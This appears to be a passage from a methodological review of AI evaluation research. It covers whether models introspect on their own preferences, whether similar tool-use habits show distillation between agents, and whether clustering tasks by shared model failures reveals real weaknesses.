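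The main analysis used 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed enough for a difference to show. A model's prompted preferences correlated more strongly with its own direct preferences than with those of unrelated models, by 0.03. But models did not predict themselves significantly better than they predicted seed copies or other members of their family. Without these comparisons to similar models, the 0.03 difference could have been mistaken for introspection. After controlling for measured similarity, models did slightly worse at predicting themselves than the trend across other pairs of models would suggest. A second experiment, on choosing the next word in a text, gave the same pattern.

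Binder and colleagues had earlier found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same facts. Song and colleagues argue that differences between the models could explain that result. Their own negative result doesn't rule out a small amount of self-knowledge, which would be hard to detect because correlations between prompted and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. Copies from different seeds are the most useful comparison, but only the OLMo 2 family had them. The researchers also accept that larger, closed models might behave differently.

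### Optional tool calls

An agent can often complete a task in several ways, so its habits might reveal where it learned them. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for signs of *distillation*, training one model on another's outputs. They tested 18 models from eight developers on customer-service tasks, such as cancelling a flight, that require calling software tools.

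Every agent that cancels a flight has to call the cancellation tool, so agreement on that call is no evidence that two models share habits. The researchers therefore count a tool as mandatory for a task if every successful model used it, and as optional if only some did. Their score is the share of optional tools on which two models made the same choice, to use it or skip it. Including the mandatory tools would have raised the scores of models outside the reference model's family by 12.2 percentage points on average.

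This separation depends on which models are in the study. Suppose two agents make the same choice on three of four optional tools, for a score of 75%. If a new model succeeds using a fifth tool that neither agent uses, the two agents now agree on four of five optional tools. Their score rises to 80% although neither has changed. Yang and colleagues tested this dependence by repeatedly removing two models at random. The ranking remained stable, but all eight models they checked scored 1.4 to 2.1 points lower on average than with the full set. The effect is small here, but analysts should not compare scores from studies that used different sets of models.

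Two further scores compare the order in which agents call tools, such as whether they check their work after making a change, and how they reuse one tool's output in later calls. A language model also rated the similarity of the agents' wording from 1 to 5. The table compares five models with the reference model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before acting, as the reference model did.

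| Model | Optional tools (%) | Order (%) | Reuse (%) | Average (%) | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 81.0 | 74.4 | 93.7 | 83.0 | 3.85 |
| Kimi-K2 (thinking) | 82.6 | 70.8 | 94.7 | 82.7 | 3.65 |
| GLM-4.6 | 80.4 | 71.9 | 88.7 | 80.3 | 3.42 |
| Kimi-K2 | 70.2 | 73.3 | 90.4 | 77.9 | 3.46 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3 | 69.4 | 87.7 | 76.1 | 2.70 |

The thinking version of Moonshot's Kimi-K2 was closer to Claude Sonnet 4.5 than Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 was, but only by 1.6 points on optional tools and 1.0 points on reuse. Changing Kimi-K2's randomness setting moved its score on optional tools by up to 4.5 points, so its lead over Opus may not be reliable.

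The reuse score is also a coarse measure. It is the cosine between two lists of three numbers, and one of these, the length of the longest chain of reused outputs, is usually much larger than the other two. Because cosine ignores overall size, two agents can score 0.99 even when one's longest chain is twice as long as the other's.

### Whether similarity can show distillation

To check that the similarity was specific to Claude, Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 50 tasks with GPT-5 as the reference. Kimi-K2 (thinking) had an average score of 81.9% with Claude and 76.1% with GPT-5, which they take to confirm that it inherited its behaviour from Claude. However, all seven non-Anthropic models in this check were closer to Claude than to GPT-5, and the gap for DeepSeek-R1 was 7.7 points, larger than the 5.8 for Kimi-K2. This could mean that many developers trained on Claude's outputs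 or that GPT-5 behaves unusually.

Their best evidence comes from a Qwen model that they trained on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completing tasks. The model's average similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek-R1, which supplied no training data, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. Distillation can therefore leave a trace specific to the teacher. The reuse score was less specific, because it rose by 0.27 for Claude but also by 0.16 for DeepSeek-R1.

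This experiment, with one student and one teacher, shows that distillation can make models similar. Similarity doesn't prove distillation, though, because it can have other causes. In a small test on 14 tasks, agreement between GPT-5 and Claude on optional tools rose from 0.21 to 0.76 without any training when the researchers ran them in a different agent framework and instructed them to use tools efficiently. Two models might also share habits because they learned from similar public text or from the same third model. Since the score is the same in both directions, it can't show which of two models learned from the other.

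A high score is a reason to investigate, but a claim of distillation needs independent evidence about training. This could be a record of the training data, or a hidden marker that the developer placed in the teacher's outputs and that later appears in the student's.

### Tasks grouped by which models fail them

Shared failures can also help group tasks. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) took 1,253 tasks from six benchmarks, keeping only those that at least one of four leading models had failed. Saban represented each task by the results of 18 models on it, plus a little information about its content from a text embedding like those used to cluster written answers. An algorithm then sorted the tasks into 25 clusters.

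Saban used a *silhouette score* to measure how distinct the clusters are. It compares each task's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other one. The score is close to 1 for well-separated clusters, around 0 for overlapping ones, and negative if tasks are mostly closer to another cluster. Saban's clusters scored 0.119, which Saban calls modest.

The clustering itself guarantees that tasks in a cluster have similar failures. Saban tried to show that the structure is nevertheless real with a permutation test:

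1. Keep the clusters found in the real data.
2. Shuffle each model's results among the tasks. Each model keeps its pass rate, but the models no longer tend to fail the same tasks.
3. Recalculate the silhouette score for the original clusters.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times.

In the run used for this test, the real data scored 0.140, while the shuffled data averaged −0.085 and never reached the real score. These particular clusters are therefore more distinct in the real data than pass rates alone would explain. However, the test did not re-run the clustering on the shuffled data, so the algorithm might still find equally distinct clusters there. Even clusters formed from pure noise would probably pass, since they would fit the noise they came from better than a shuffled version of it.

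The remedy is to repeat the clustering after each shuffle. The study that calibrated layer comparisons repeated its search in the same way. Saban decided against this because 1,000 repeats would take too much computing, but 99 would be enough to test for significance at the 1% level.

Even with new clusters for each shuffle, the test would not show that the models have distinct kinds of weakness. Shuffling removes differences in difficulty between tasks, so the real data could score better than the shuffled data just because some tasks are hard for every model. Error consistency has the same problem.

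Missing results could also create clusters. Results were missing for 55.2% of the entries, mainly because 12 of the 18 models had no results on three of the benchmarks. Saban filled each gap with the model's average, so tasks can look alike because the same models have no results on them. Shuffling breaks up this pattern too. Other ways of handling the gaps gave 10 to 14 clusters and silhouette scores from 0.562 to 0.775, so the result depends heavily on this choice.

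Some shared failures may come from the scoring. At least one of the four leading models failed 98% of the tasks in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, but only 18% of those in HumanEval, which also tests short programs. A fault in how the software checks MBPP answers could explain the difference and make the models appear to share a weakness that none of them has.

A better test leaves out one model, forms the clusters from the other 17, and uses those clusters to choose tasks for testing the omitted model. With 50 tasks chosen this way, the estimated ranking of the model's weaknesses had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the ranking from its full results. Choosing tasks at random gave 0.34, and spreading them across the benchmarks gave 0.64. With 100 tasks, using the clusters was no better than spreading tasks across the benchmarks (0.74 compared with 0.76).

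The left-out model's results did not shape the clusters, so this is fairly independent evidence that the clusters help in choosing a small set of test tasks. But any scoring fault would affect that model too. To find out whether a cluster represents a real weakness, a researcher could write new tasks of the same kind, check the scoring by hand, and see whether the same models fail. Saban has released 1,203 new tasks aimed at the clusters, which could be a starting point. However, the kind of task some clusters contain may be unclear. A second language model checked the labels of an earlier set of 15 clusters and judged that only 55% of the sampled tasks fitted their cluster's label.
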